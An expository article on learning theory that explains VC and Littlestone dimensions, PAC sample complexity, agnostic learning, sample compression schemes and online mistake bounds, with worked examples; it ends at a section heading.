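# VC, Littlestone and related dimensions: how they differ and what each controls in learning

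## What are these dimensions, and what do they count?

In learning theory, a combinatorial dimension is a number that measures how hard it is to learn a rule when the learner knows only which collection of rules it comes from. For rules that sort things into two classes, two such numbers matter most. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension governs learning from random examples, and the Littlestone dimension governs learning from examples picked by an adversary. Both depend only on the collection of rules, not on the learning algorithm or the data. They can differ so much that some collections are easy to learn from random examples but impossible to learn against an adversary.

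### Points, labels and hypotheses

Points are the things to classify, such as numbers, lists of measurements or images. A labeled example is a point together with a label, 0 or 1. A hypothesis is a function that gives each point a label, and a hypothesis class, written H, is a set of hypotheses. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the set-up with medical images, where the points are scans, label 1 means that the scan shows a certain abnormality, and H could be the set of all neural networks with one particular architecture. The learner knows H from the start but learns about the labels only from labeled examples.

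How well the learner can do depends on how the labels relate to H. Data are realizable when some hypothesis in H fits all of them without error. The learner can then discard every hypothesis that disagrees with an example it has seen, and the remaining hypotheses form the version space. Data are agnostic when no such fit is assumed. The labels may be noisy, so that the same point appears once with label 0 and once with label 1, or they may follow a definite rule outside H. For example, a detailed scan may determine whether the patient has the abnormality, but through a rule too complicated for H to contain. Perfect prediction may be impossible in the agnostic case, so theorists measure how much worse the learner does than the best hypothesis in H.

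### Two ways for examples to arrive

In the statistical setting, examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. The learner receives a batch of examples and outputs a predictor, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from the same distribution. In 1984 Leslie Valiant turned this into a formal criterion, now called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. It requires the error to be small with high probability over the sample, whatever the distribution. The number of examples that suffices is the sample complexity.

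Online learning has no separate training phase. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, describes it as a sequence of trials. In each trial a point arrives, the learner predicts its label, and then it finds out whether the prediction was right. Littlestone assumes nothing about which points arrive or in what order, so the analysis has to cover the worst case, which theorists picture as an adversary who knows the learning algorithm and chooses each point to cause mistakes. The learner is judged by its total number of mistakes. A mistake bound limits how many errors the learner makes but not when it makes them, because the adversary can repeat one point for a million trials before showing a new one.

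### Shattered sets and the VC dimension

H shatters a finite set of points if, for every way of labeling the points with 0s and 1s, some hypothesis in H produces exactly that labeling. A set of d points has 2^d labelings, so H needs at least 2^d hypotheses to shatter it. The VC dimension of H, written VC, is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

Suppose the points are real numbers and each hypothesis labels the numbers inside some interval 1 and the rest 0. This class shatters any two points because an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither. It shatters no three points, since an interval that covers the outer two also covers the middle one. The class therefore has VC dimension 2.

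Suppose each hypothesis gives label 1 to all points in the plane on one side of a straight line. The three corners of a triangle are shattered, because a line can separate any corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side. No set of four points is shattered, because by Radon's theorem any four points in the plane can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no line can put those two groups on opposite sides. The VC dimension is therefore 3. Three points in a row are not shattered, since no line isolates the middle one, but the definition requires only one shattered set of size three.

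Some classes have infinite VC dimension. For example, the class of all functions on an infinite set of points shatters every finite subset.

### Littlestone trees and the Littlestone dimension

The Littlestone dimension replaces the set of points with a tree of them. In a complete binary tree of depth d, each internal node holds a point, and the two edges below it are labelled 0 and 1. Nodes at the same level may hold different points. A path from the root to a leaf passes d points and assigns each a label. The tree is a Littlestone tree for H if, for each of the 2^d paths, some hypothesis in H gives the points on that path those labels. The Littlestone dimension, Ldim, is the depth of the deepest such tree, or infinity if such trees can be arbitrarily deep.

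Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, state the same definition using functions. The point at step t is a function of the previous t − 1 labels, and for every string of d labels, H must contain a hypothesis that matches the string at each step. Each path has d points, but the whole tree can contain up to 2^d − 1.

In a shattered tree, the hypothesis for each path has to match the labels only at the points on that path. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate this in *Agnostic Online Learning* with a tree of depth two that has three points, v1 at the root and v2 and v3 below it, and four hypotheses, one per path. Their table of labels has question marks at v3 for the two hypotheses on the left half of the tree, and at v2 for the other two, which means either label would work there. A shattered set of three points would need eight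 hypotheses, because every combination of labels must occur.

An infinite Ldim means that H has Littlestone trees of every finite depth. This is a weaker condition than having a single infinite tree, and the difference matters for how fast the error falls under one fixed distribution.

### Both dimensions count questions

Aberlé, Quinn and Saday (2026), in *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water*, describe the VC dimension (VC) and the Littlestone dimension (Ldim) as two ways of counting how many questions of the form "what is the label of x?" someone can ask while every combination of answers remains possible. A combination is possible if some hypothesis in H agrees with all of its answers. VC is the largest number of questions when the questioner must list them all before hearing any answer, and Ldim is the largest number when each question can depend on the earlier answers.

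This also explains why the VC dimension applies to learning from a fixed distribution and the Littlestone dimension to learning against an adversary. Points from a fixed distribution don't depend on earlier labels, so they could all be drawn at once, whereas an adversary can choose each point after seeing the labels of the previous ones.

Because one hypothesis must agree with all the answers, earlier answers can determine later ones. Suppose each hypothesis is a threshold on the interval from 0 to 1, which labels x as 1 if x is at or above some cut-off and 0 otherwise. If the questioner asks about 1/2 and the answer is 1, the cut-off is at most 1/2. Asking about 3/4 is then pointless, because the answer must also be 1. Asking about 1/4 is still useful, because the cut-off could be on either side of it.

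VC is never larger than Ldim, because a questioner who can adapt can also use a fixed list of questions. Littlestone shows this by turning a shattered set into a Littlestone tree, with the first point at the root, the second point at both nodes of the next level, and so on. Ldim is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses in H. Any two paths in a tree split at some node, and the hypotheses that match them disagree about the point there. Each path therefore needs its own hypothesis, so a tree of depth d needs at least 2^d of them.

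### Four thresholds on three points

The two dimensions differ even on a very small class. The points are 1, 2 and 3, and the hypotheses are h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, where hₐ labels x as 1 if x ≥ a and 0 otherwise.

| | point 1 | point 2 | point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The class shatters any single point. Point 2, for instance, gets label 1 from h₁ and label 0 from h₄. If a hypothesis gives the smaller of two points label 1, that point is at or above the threshold, so the larger point is too and also gets label 1. No hypothesis labels the smaller point 1 and the larger point 0, so the class shatters none of the three pairs and its VC dimension is 1.

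For the tree, put point 2 at the root.

If its label is 0, the remaining hypotheses are h₃ and h₄. They label point 3 differently, so point 3 goes at this node. Label 1 leads to h₃, and label 0 leads to h₄.

If point 2 has label 1, h₁ and h₂ remain. They label point 1 differently, so point 1 goes at the other node, where label 1 leads to h₁ and label 0 leads to h₂.

All four paths end at a hypothesis that agrees with every label along the way, so this is a Littlestone tree of depth two. A tree of depth three would need eight hypotheses and the class has only four, so Ldim is 2.

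This tree is a binary search for the threshold, and no other tree of depth two works. With point 1 at the root, the label 1 leaves only h₁, so the labels of the other points are already determined. Likewise, with point 3 at the root, the label 0 leaves only h₄. The root must therefore be point 2. The right next point depends on the label of point 2, but a list fixed in advance cannot adapt to the labels. In the online setting, an adversary can use the tree to force two mistakes. It shows point 2 and declares the learner's prediction wrong, then shows point 1 if the declared label was 1 or point 3 if it was 0, and declares the prediction wrong again. Some hypothesis in H is consistent with both declared labels.

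Littlestone gave this example with the labels swapped and 2^n − 1 points instead of three. The VC dimension stays at 1 however many points there are, while the Littlestone dimension is n.

Choosing questions adaptively does not always make Ldim larger than VC. If H consists of every labeling of d points, those points form a shattered set, so VC is d. Ldim is also d, because a repeated question has only one possible answer, so no path in a Littlestone tree can have more than d points. A large class can also have a small dimension. Blanchard and Kpotufe give the example of all hypotheses on an infinite set of points that assign label 1 to at most k points. This class is infinite, but both dimensions equal k. Any k points are shattered, so VC is at least k. Ldim is at most k, because a Littlestone tree of depth k + 1 would have a path on which k + 1 different points all get label 1, and no hypothesis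 in the class allows that.

### Where the two ideas came from

By Bernoulli's theorem, the frequency of one event in a long run of trials approaches its probability. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis (1971) asked when this holds for a whole class of events at once, using the same sample. They counted the largest number of different subsets that the class can pick out of r points, and proved that this count either equals 2^r for every r or grows no faster than a power of r. The largest r for which the count equals 2^r is now called the VC dimension.

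They made the discovery in 1966 and announced it in a three-page note in 1968. Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight* that the note already gives building learning algorithms as the reason for wanting such a law, although it does not spell out the dimension itself. In their 1974 book, Vapnik and Chervonenkis called the number the "capacity" of the class. The name "Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension" seems to appear first in a 1986 article by Anselm Blumer and colleagues, according to *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015).

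Nick Littlestone wanted algorithms that make few mistakes when most of the attributes in the data are irrelevant. To find out how well such an algorithm could do, he defined mistake trees and proved that the depth of the largest complete one equals the smallest worst-case number of mistakes any algorithm can achieve. He called that number the optimal mistake bound. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz later named it the Littlestone dimension and extended the theory from realizable to agnostic data.

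### The learning situations

Since then theorists have tied these two dimensions, and several relatives, to a range of learning situations:

- When examples are random and the guarantee must hold for every distribution, the VC dimension determines how many examples the learner needs.
- When an adversary chooses every point, the Littlestone dimension determines how many mistakes the learner can be made to suffer.
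- An adversary may have limited freedom. It may have to reveal all the points before the first prediction, or it may be able to change the distribution only a few times, a case for which Aberlé and colleagues define a dimension that runs from VC to Ldim.
- A learner may have to protect the people in its data, so that changing one example barely changes the distribution of its output. Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, recount the surprising result that such private learning is possible, in the standard approximate sense, exactly when Ldim is finite, even though the examples arrive at random.
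- When the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows, infinite trees determine how fast the error can fall. Among them are VCL trees, which combine shattered sets with Littlestone trees, and a further number, the VCL dimension, refines the answer.
- The fixed-distribution question has variants in which the learner must use a standard method, such as picking any hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample, or in which the data are agnostic.
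- With more than two labels other dimensions take over, among them the Natarajan and Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimensions, which *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) lists beside the VC and Littlestone dimensions as further cases of one recurring pattern.

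## How many random examples does the VC dimension say a learner needs?

On realizable data, the number of random examples a learner needs is proportional to the VC dimension and inversely proportional to the error allowed. The lower bound dates from 1989. The matching upper bound came only in 2016, because the most natural method, choosing any hypothesis that fits the sample, sometimes needs more examples than necessary.

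### The PAC guarantee

An unknown target hypothesis in H labels n independent points drawn from a distribution D. The learner must output a predictor with error at most ε, but it may fail with probability at most δ because any method can do badly on an unlucky sample. A learner PAC-learns H with n examples if it meets this requirement for every D and every target in H. The sample complexity is the smallest n with which some learner PAC-learns H.

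The same sample size n has to work for every distribution, including distributions that depend on n. Faster rates are possible when the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows.

A learner may output a predictor outside H, but a proper learner always outputs a member of H. A consistent learner outputs a member of H that makes no errors on the sample. On realizable data, consistent learning is the same as empirical risk minimization (ERM).

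For a class of VC dimension d, the sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, meaning that it lies between two constant multiples of this formula, with the same constants for every class. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) give this as the current form of the theorem in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*.

### Why fewer examples are not enough

Suppose H shatters the points x₁, …, x_d. Put probability 1 − 8ε on x₁ and spread the remaining 8ε evenly over the other d − 1 points. Label each of these rare points by a fair coin toss. H contains a hypothesis that matches each possible labeling, so the data are always realizable.

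If the learner gets (d − 1)/(16ε) examples, an average of (d − 1)/2 land on rare points, so on average at least half of the rare points never appear in the sample. The labels in the sample give no information about the labels of the missing points, so any guess there is wrong with probability 1/2. The missing points hold at least 4ε of probability on average, so they add at least 2ε to the average error. The rare points contribute at most 8ε to the error in total, so their average contribution can reach 2ε only if the error exceeds ε with probability at least 1/7. This probability is an average over the coin tosses that set the labels, so for any given learner, some fixed labeling makes the error exceed ε at least that often.

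For example, when d = 101 and ε = 0.01, there are 100 rare points with a total probability of 8%. On average, only 50 of 625 sampled examples fall on them.

The log(1/δ)/ε term arises even with only two hypotheses that agree at one point and differ at another. If the point where they differ has probability just over ε, then n examples all miss it with probability about (1 − ε)^n, and the learner's guess at that point is then wrong for one of the two hypotheses. Pushing the probability of a miss below δ takes about ln(1/δ)/ε examples.

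Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved the combined lower bound in 1989. If the VC dimension is infinite, their construction works for every d, so no finite number of examples is enough.

### Counting labelings

A hypothesis with error above ε agrees with n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). If H is finite, the probability that some such hypothesis agrees with all n examples is at most |H|e^(−εn). This gives an upper bound: (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples suffice for every consistent learner. The bound is useless when H is infinite, but even an infinite class produces only finitely many labelings of any m points, and the VC dimension limits their number.

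By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) labelings of m points. This sum is at most (m + 1)^d, a polynomial in m, whereas the number of possible labelings is 2^m. For example, intervals on the line have VC dimension 2 and produce 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 possible labelings of ten points.

The lemma follows from a slightly stronger fact: any set F of labelings of m points shatters at least |F| subsets of those points, counting the empty set. The proof is by induction on m. For any point x, let F₀ and F₁ be the labelings in F that give x the labels 0 and 1. By induction, F₀ shatters at least |F₀| subsets of the other points and F₁ at least |F₁|. F shatters all of these too. If F₀ and F₁ both shatter a subset S, F also shatters S together with x, because both labels of x occur with every labeling of S. This extra subset makes up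 for counting S twice, so F shatters at least |F₀| + |F₁| = |F| subsets. If F comes from a class of VC dimension d, all of these subsets have size at most d, so |F| is at most the number of such subsets, which is the lemma.

### The double-sample argument

The labelings of the sample alone are not enough to bound a hypothesis's true error, because that error also depends on points outside the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by imagining a second sample of the same size, which the learner never sees.

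Suppose some hypothesis fits all n examples in the first sample but has error above ε. If n is at least 8/ε, it makes at least εn/2 mistakes on the second sample with probability at least one half. So the chance that such a hypothesis exists is at most twice the chance that some hypothesis makes no mistakes on the first sample and at least εn/2 on the second.

Now draw all 2n points together and split them into two halves at random. H produces at most (2en/d)^d labelings of the 2n points. For a labeling with k mistakes, the random split puts all k into the second half with probability at most 2^(−k). The chance of being misled is therefore at most

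2 · (2en/d)^d · 2^(−εn/2).

The middle factor grows only polynomially in n and the last one shrinks exponentially, so the product falls below δ once n is on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in 1989 that this bound holds for every consistent learner.

The d term in the upper bound has a factor of log(1/ε) that the lower bound lacks. This factor comes from the number of labelings, whose logarithm is about d log(n/d), and n/d is at least of order 1/ε.

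### Learners that need the extra factor

Some consistent learners do need the ln(1/ε) factor. Take the class of hypotheses that give label 1 to at most d points, and let the target label everything 0. Let D be uniform on slightly fewer than d/ε points. A consistent learner can output a hypothesis that gives label 1 to d points missing from the sample, which has error just above ε. It can do this until fewer than d points are missing, which takes about (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples by the coupon collector calculation. A consistent learner that gives label 1 only to points it has seen with label 1 makes no error here.

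In some other classes, every proper learner needs the log(1/ε) factor. Suppose each hypothesis gives label 1 to exactly one of 100 points, and D is uniform on the 99 points that the target labels 0, so the learner never sees a label 1. A proper learner must pick one point to label 1, and every wrong choice has error 1/99, just above ε = 0.01. To identify the target, it has to see all 99 other points, which takes about 510 examples on average. An improper learner can predict 0 everywhere and have zero error without any data. With about 1/ε points instead of 100, the class still has VC dimension 1, and a proper learner needs on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) examples.

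So a learner that achieves the optimal order for every class has to be improper.

### The one-inclusion graph

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found an improper learner whose bound on average error has no logarithmic factor. It builds a one-inclusion graph from the n sample points and the new point whose label it must predict. Each node is a labeling that H produces on these n + 1 points, and an edge joins any two labelings that differ at exactly one point. The sample gives every label except the new point's, so either one node fits, which determines the prediction, or two nodes joined by an edge fit.

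A prediction rule draws an arrow on each edge, pointing to the labeling that the learner would choose. If each of the n + 1 points is held out in turn, the learner errs once for each arrow that leaves the true labeling. For a class of VC dimension d, the graph and all its subgraphs have at most d times as many edges as nodes, so one can draw the arrows so that at most d leave any node. All n + 1 points are equally likely to be the new one, so the expected error is at most d/(n + 1).

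In the earlier example with three points and four thresholds, the labelings 000, 001, 011 and 111 form a path. If every arrow points toward 111, at most one arrow leaves each node, which matches the VC dimension of 1. So the expected error after two examples is at most 1/3.

PAC learning requires the error to be small with high probability, not only on average. An average error of d/n guarantees only that the error stays below d/(δn) with probability 1 − δ. This multiplies the number of examples by 1/δ, whereas the lower bound only adds log(1/δ)/ε. In 2023 Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that some versions of the one-inclusion algorithm do no better than this.

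### Majority votes

Steve Hanneke removed the factor in 2016, building on a construction by Hans Simon. His algorithm finds a consistent hypothesis for each of many carefully chosen, overlapping parts of the sample, then takes their majority vote. Its error is optimal up to a constant factor, but the number of parts grows polynomially with the sample size, and each part is a constant fraction of the sample.

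Bagging, a standard heuristic that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, is much simpler. It draws random sub-samples of the data with replacement, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging is also optimal and that a logarithmic number of sub-samples is enough. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) analyzes how much computation it takes to train another optimal majority vote, also with a logarithmic number of voters.

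Three voters are enough if the learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, runs any consistent learning algorithm on each, and takes the majority vote. In 2024, Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that this rule has the optimal average error and that its high-probability bound is optimal up to a doubly logarithmic factor. In June 2026, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy removed that factor in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

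The vote is wrong at a point only if at least two of the three hypotheses are wrong there, so their proof bounds the overlap between the error regions of two hypotheses trained on independent blocks of m examples. If p(x) is the probability that a hypothesis trained on a random block errs at x, the expected overlap is the average of p(x)² over random points x.

Suppose the points with p(x) > a have total probability β. A block places about βm examples among these points, and the hypothesis fits them all, yet on average it errs on more than a fraction a of the region. By the classical bound, applied inside the region, βm is then at most of order (d/a) log(1/a), so β is at most of order (d/(am)) log(1/a). The overlap is the average of p(x)², which equals the integral of 2aβ over a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound on β, and the integral of log(1/a) is finite, so the overlap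 is at most of order d/m, with no logarithm. For a single hypothesis the factor a is absent, and the integral diverges near zero. A similar argument for higher moments of the overlap gives the dependence on δ.

Because the bounds match, computing the VC dimension of a class gives its sample complexity. Hanneke and colleagues apply this to programs that write text one token at a time. They take a class of binary rules for choosing the next token, run each rule for T steps, and ask a learner to predict the last token from the prompt. If the examples show only the last token, this is ordinary PAC learning. The VC dimension of the resulting class can grow with T at essentially any rate between constant and linear, and the number of examples needed grows with it.

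If the training examples also show every intermediate token, the number of examples needed has an upper bound that does not depend on T. The VC dimension of the end-to-end class no longer determines that number, because each example contains more information than the label the learner has to predict.

### Rectangles with error and failure probability of 5%

Suppose each hypothesis labels the points inside some axis-aligned rectangle 1 and the rest 0. The class shatters four points arranged as a diamond. It cannot shatter any five points, because a rectangle containing the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of them also contains the remaining one. The VC dimension is therefore 4.

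For ε = δ = 0.05, different arguments give very different numbers:

| Argument | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from two hypotheses, for deterministic learners | at least 59 |
| Optimal formula (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, with constant 1 | 140 |
| Smallest rectangle around the positive examples | 351 suffice |
| Classical bound, any consistent learner | 3,854 suffice |
| Majority of three, with the constant in the proof | about 1.4 billion suffice |

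The classical figure uses an explicit form of the bound that Rawal and Zhivotovskiy take from the 1989 paper by Blumer and colleagues, in which the failure probability is at most 2(13/ε)^(2d) e^(−εn/4). As the last row shows, a bound of optimal order can be a poor guide to the actual sample size. The theorem for the majority of three has a constant of ten million, which makes it weaker than the classical bound for any realistic ε. The constant is that large because the proof is simple, and it doesn't mean the method needs that many examples.

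The 351 comes from an argument specific to rectangles. The smallest rectangle that contains the positive examples lies inside the target, so it errs only in the gap between the two. Suppose a strip runs along the inside of each side of the target, wide enough to have probability ε/4. If the sample hits all four strips, the gap lies within them and the error is at most ε. The chance that n examples miss at least one strip is at most 4e^(−εn/4), which is below δ once n reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). This bound has no log(1/ε) factor because the strips depend only on the target and the distribution, whereas the general proof has to cover every hypothesis that might fit the sample.

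### Agnostic data and uniform convergence

When no hypothesis in H is guaranteed to fit the data perfectly, the learner must come within ε of the lowest error that any hypothesis in H achieves. This takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. At ε = 0.05, the d term is 20 times as large as in the realizable case, ignoring constants.

The square in 1/ε² comes from noise in the labels. It takes about 1/ε² tosses to tell a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε from one that does so with probability 1/2 − ε. If each of d shattered points has its own such coin, which decides the label every time the point appears, the learner has to investigate d coins separately and needs about d/ε² examples.

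The upper bound rests on uniform convergence. A class H has this property if a large enough sample makes the observed error of every hypothesis in H close to its true error at the same time, whatever the distribution. Suppose every observed error is within ε/2 of the corresponding true error. The ERM hypothesis has the lowest observed error, so its true error is at most ε/2 above the observed error of the best hypothesis in H. That observed error is at most ε/2 above the best hypothesis's true error, so the true error of ERM is within ε of the best.

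For classes with labels 0 and 1, uniform convergence holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Waknine, 2026) shows that the sharp worst-case number of examples is of order d/ε². The double-sample argument alone leaves a logarithm here too, which a technique called chaining removes. Chaining approximates the hypotheses at ever finer scales and bounds the small differences between successive approximations, instead of treating every labeling as a separate large risk. As a result, plain ERM achieves the optimal order on agnostic data, even though it can fall short on realizable data.

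In the realizable case, a learner does not need uniform convergence, which requires an accurate error estimate for every hypothesis, including those with error near one half. The learner only has to avoid hypotheses that fit the sample perfectly but have true error above ε.

Waknine also extended the d/ε² order to real-valued functions. Here d is the fat-shattering dimension at a scale γ, the size of the largest set of points on which functions in the class can go above or below chosen reference values by a margin of γ in every combination. The 2026 theorem reaches error γ + ε with on the order of d/ε² examples. Earlier results achieved either the optimal number of examples or the optimal scale, but not both.

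### Labels without noise

When a fixed rule outside H determines every label, the agnostic lower bound has to simulate its coin flips indirectly, because each point always has the same label. A learner can memorize the labels it has seen and predict those points correctly.

How much this helps depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of points on which two hypotheses disagree. If K is infinite, the number of examples still grows as 1/ε². For finite K, Ben-David and Urner proved an upper bound of order K/ε, up to logarithms. In November 2026 Ben-David and colleagues improved it to order K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε for fixed δ, again up to logarithms. For every d and every sufficiently large K, some class with VC dimension d and diameter K needs that many examples. With K = 1,000 and d = 1, the factor multiplying 1/ε falls from 1,000 to 10.

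A rough calculation, ignoring constants, shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose two hypotheses disagree on K points, with one labeling them all 1 and the other all 0. A small total probability p is spread over these points, and each point's label is set once by a coin with a slight bias b whose direction the learner doesn't know. Choosing the wrong hypothesis then adds about pb to the error rate, so p has to be about ε/b for the mistake to add about ε.

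A sample of n examples reveals about np of the K labels. Once np reaches 1/b², the learner can detect the direction of the bias. Memorizing also helps, because the learner is right about the labels it has seen, while even the better hypothesis is wrong on nearly half of them. This gain makes up for the loss from not knowing the direction once np/K is about b. The problem is hardest when the two thresholds for np are equal, at b = K^(−1/3) and np = K^(2/3). Substituting p = ε/b gives n = K^(1/3)/ε.

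The matching algorithm combines memorization with ERM. Ben-David and Urner's earlier algorithm only memorized.

### A class where the theorem fails

The upper-bound proof works only if the event "some hypothesis in H fits the first sample and errs often on the second" has a probability. For an infinite class it may not, even if every hypothesis is a measurable set. Blumer and colleagues therefore required H to be "well-behaved", a condition that makes the relevant sets of samples measurable. They also gave an example in which the theorem fails without this condition, but the example assumes the Continuum Hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute.

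de Arruda Campos, Fernandes and de Oliveira Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, removed that assumption. Using only the standard axioms, they built an increasing chain of Borel sets in the interval from 0 to 1. Borel sets are those that one can build from intervals by countably many unions, intersections and complements. Each set in the chain has probability zero, but the chain is so long (uncountable) that its union Y has outer probability one, which means that no measurable set with smaller probability contains Y. The class consists of the chain together with the empty set and the whole interval. Its members are nested, so no pair of points can receive all four labelings, and the VC dimension is 1.

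The learner outputs the smallest set in the chain that contains all the points it has seen with label 1. If it has seen no such points, it outputs the empty set, and if some of them lie outside Y, it outputs the whole interval. This rule always fits the sample. When the target is the whole interval and the sample lies in Y, the output is a set of probability zero, so the error is 1. Such samples have outer probability one for every sample size n, so more data does not help.

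The chain breaks the symmetry that the double-sample argument uses. If two points of Y are drawn at random and the first is fixed, the sets up to the place where it enters the chain have probability zero, so the second point almost surely enters later. If the second is fixed instead, the first almost surely enters later. If the event that the second point enters later were measurable, the two calculations would have to give it the same probability, but they give one and zero. The double-sample argument randomly splits 2n points into two halves, and this step relies on the two orders being interchangeable.

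The example shows that one particular consistent learner fails. De Arruda Campos and colleagues leave open whether another learner could succeed on the same class. The classes people use in practice avoid this problem. The condition holds, for instance, if H has a countable subset whose members can approximate every hypothesis point by point. Rectangles satisfy this because those with rational corners form such a subset.

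### Learning by compression

In 1986, Littlestone and Warmuth proposed another way to explain why learning works. Many learning algorithms output a predictor that depends on only a few of the examples. A sample compression scheme of size k for H consists of two maps. The compressor takes a realizable sample of any size and keeps at most k of its examples, perhaps adding a short string of bits. The reconstructor uses only those examples and bits to produce a predictor that is correct on the entire original sample.

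Rectangles have a compression scheme of size 4. The compressor keeps a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest positive example. The reconstructor outputs the smallest rectangle that contains them, which also contains all the other positive examples. It contains no negative examples because it lies inside the target rectangle. If there are no positive examples, the compressor keeps nothing and the reconstructor predicts 0 everywhere.

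A class with such a scheme is PAC learnable, and the proof does not use the VC dimension. Once the k positions the compressor keeps and the extra bits are fixed, the predictor depends only on those k examples, so the other n − k are a fresh test of it. If its error is above ε, it labels all of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−k). Summing this bound over all choices of positions and bits gives the guarantee. For rectangles with ε = δ = 0.05, this requires 483 examples, not far from the 351 of the strip argument. In general, the sum over positions adds a logarithmic factor, and the number of examples is of order (k log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

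Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether, conversely, every class of VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. Floyd and Warmuth later conjectured that a size of order d is enough. Some classes need at least d examples, and nobody has found a class of functions with labels 0 and 1 that needs more than d.

For general classes, the early schemes used boosting and kept about d log m examples out of m, so their size grew with the sample. Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, gave the first scheme whose size depends only on d, with a bound of 2^O(d). By the PAC theorem, for any weighting of the sample points, some O(d) examples are enough to train a hypothesis that is right on at least two thirds of the weight. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives a single probability distribution over such hypotheses under which every sample point gets its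 correct label with probability at least 2/3. The majority vote of a small random selection from this distribution is then right on every point. The compressor keeps the few examples used to train each selected hypothesis, along with bits that record which examples belong together.

The size of that selection depends on the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension of the class with the roles of points and hypotheses swapped. The dual VC dimension can be exponential in d.

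In *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (November 2026), Cai, Gupta and colleagues reduced the size to order d² log² d examples, plus order d log² d bits. They also reconstruct a weighted majority vote, but they specify the voters differently. The compressor and the reconstructor agree beforehand on an ordering of the hypotheses in H. The compressor then sends some sample points W without their labels. These points divide H into cells of hypotheses that label W the same way, and the first hypothesis in each cell becomes a voter. The reconstructor can work out the voters from W alone, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most (|W| + 1)^d of them.

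To set the voters' weights, the compressor repeatedly finds the sample point on which the current weighted vote does worst and reduces the weight of every voter that is wrong there. After a number of rounds of order d log d, the average of the weights gives a vote that is right on every point. The compressor sends the points it found, with their labels, and the reconstructor repeats the same updates.

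This works only if the voters can be weighted so that a voter drawn at random according to the weights is wrong with probability at most 1/4 at every sample point. Most of the proof goes into choosing W so that such a weighting exists. The construction maintains a probability distribution over H that is nearly always right on the sample, and it starts with all the probability on the target. Each round moves probability toward hypotheses earlier in the list, as far as a small error allowance permits, and then adds points to W. Either at least a quarter of the total probability is now on the voters, and the process ends, or the probability has spread over more cells.

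Entropy measures this spread, and each unfinished round raises it by at least a fixed amount. But the entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of cells, and that logarithm is at most d log(|W| + 1). So there are at most on the order of d log d rounds. Each adds on the order of d log d new points, so the final batch has on the order of d² log² d points.

Cogentic, a set of cooperating AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof without human help. The researchers told it to aim for the full conjecture or, failing that, a polynomial or at least subexponential bound, and gave it no hints about the method. Its first scheme had size about d¹⁶, which it improved to about d⁶, d³ and finally d² log² d, at a total cost of about $344. The researchers then simplified the proof and connected it to earlier work.

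The majority votes in these schemes usually lie outside H. Later in November, Chernikov's *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026) constructed, for every VC class H, a scheme whose reconstructor always outputs a member of H, but the scheme's size is again exponential in d. The conjecture that a size of order d is enough for ordinary compression is still open.

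## How many mistakes does the Littlestone dimension allow against an adversary?

On realizable data, the best deterministic learner makes exactly Ldim(H) mistakes in the worst case. This result, Littlestone's theorem, has no hidden constants, unlike the PAC bounds, and its proof constructs the learner. The worst-case number of mistakes changes if the learner can randomize, if it must predict using hypotheses from H, or if no hypothesis in H fits the data.

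### The mistake-bound game

Both players know H. In each round the adversary shows a point, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the correct one. The adversary may reveal any label as long as some hypothesis in H agrees with all the labels so far, so it need not choose a target at the start. This freedom doesn't help against a deterministic learner, because the adversary could work out all the learner's predictions beforehand and choose the target accordingly. The optimal mistake bound of H is the smallest number M for which some deterministic learner makes at most M mistakes in every game, however long.

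The adversary can force mistakes by walking down a Littlestone tree. It shows the point at the root, waits for the prediction, reveals the opposite label, and follows the edge with that label to the next point. In a tree of depth d, this forces d mistakes. By the definition of the tree, some hypothesis in H agrees with all d revealed labels, so the sequence is realizable. The adversary can therefore force every deterministic learner to make at least Ldim mistakes. If Ldim is infinite, as it is for thresholds on the real line, the adversary can force any finite number of mistakes.

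### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

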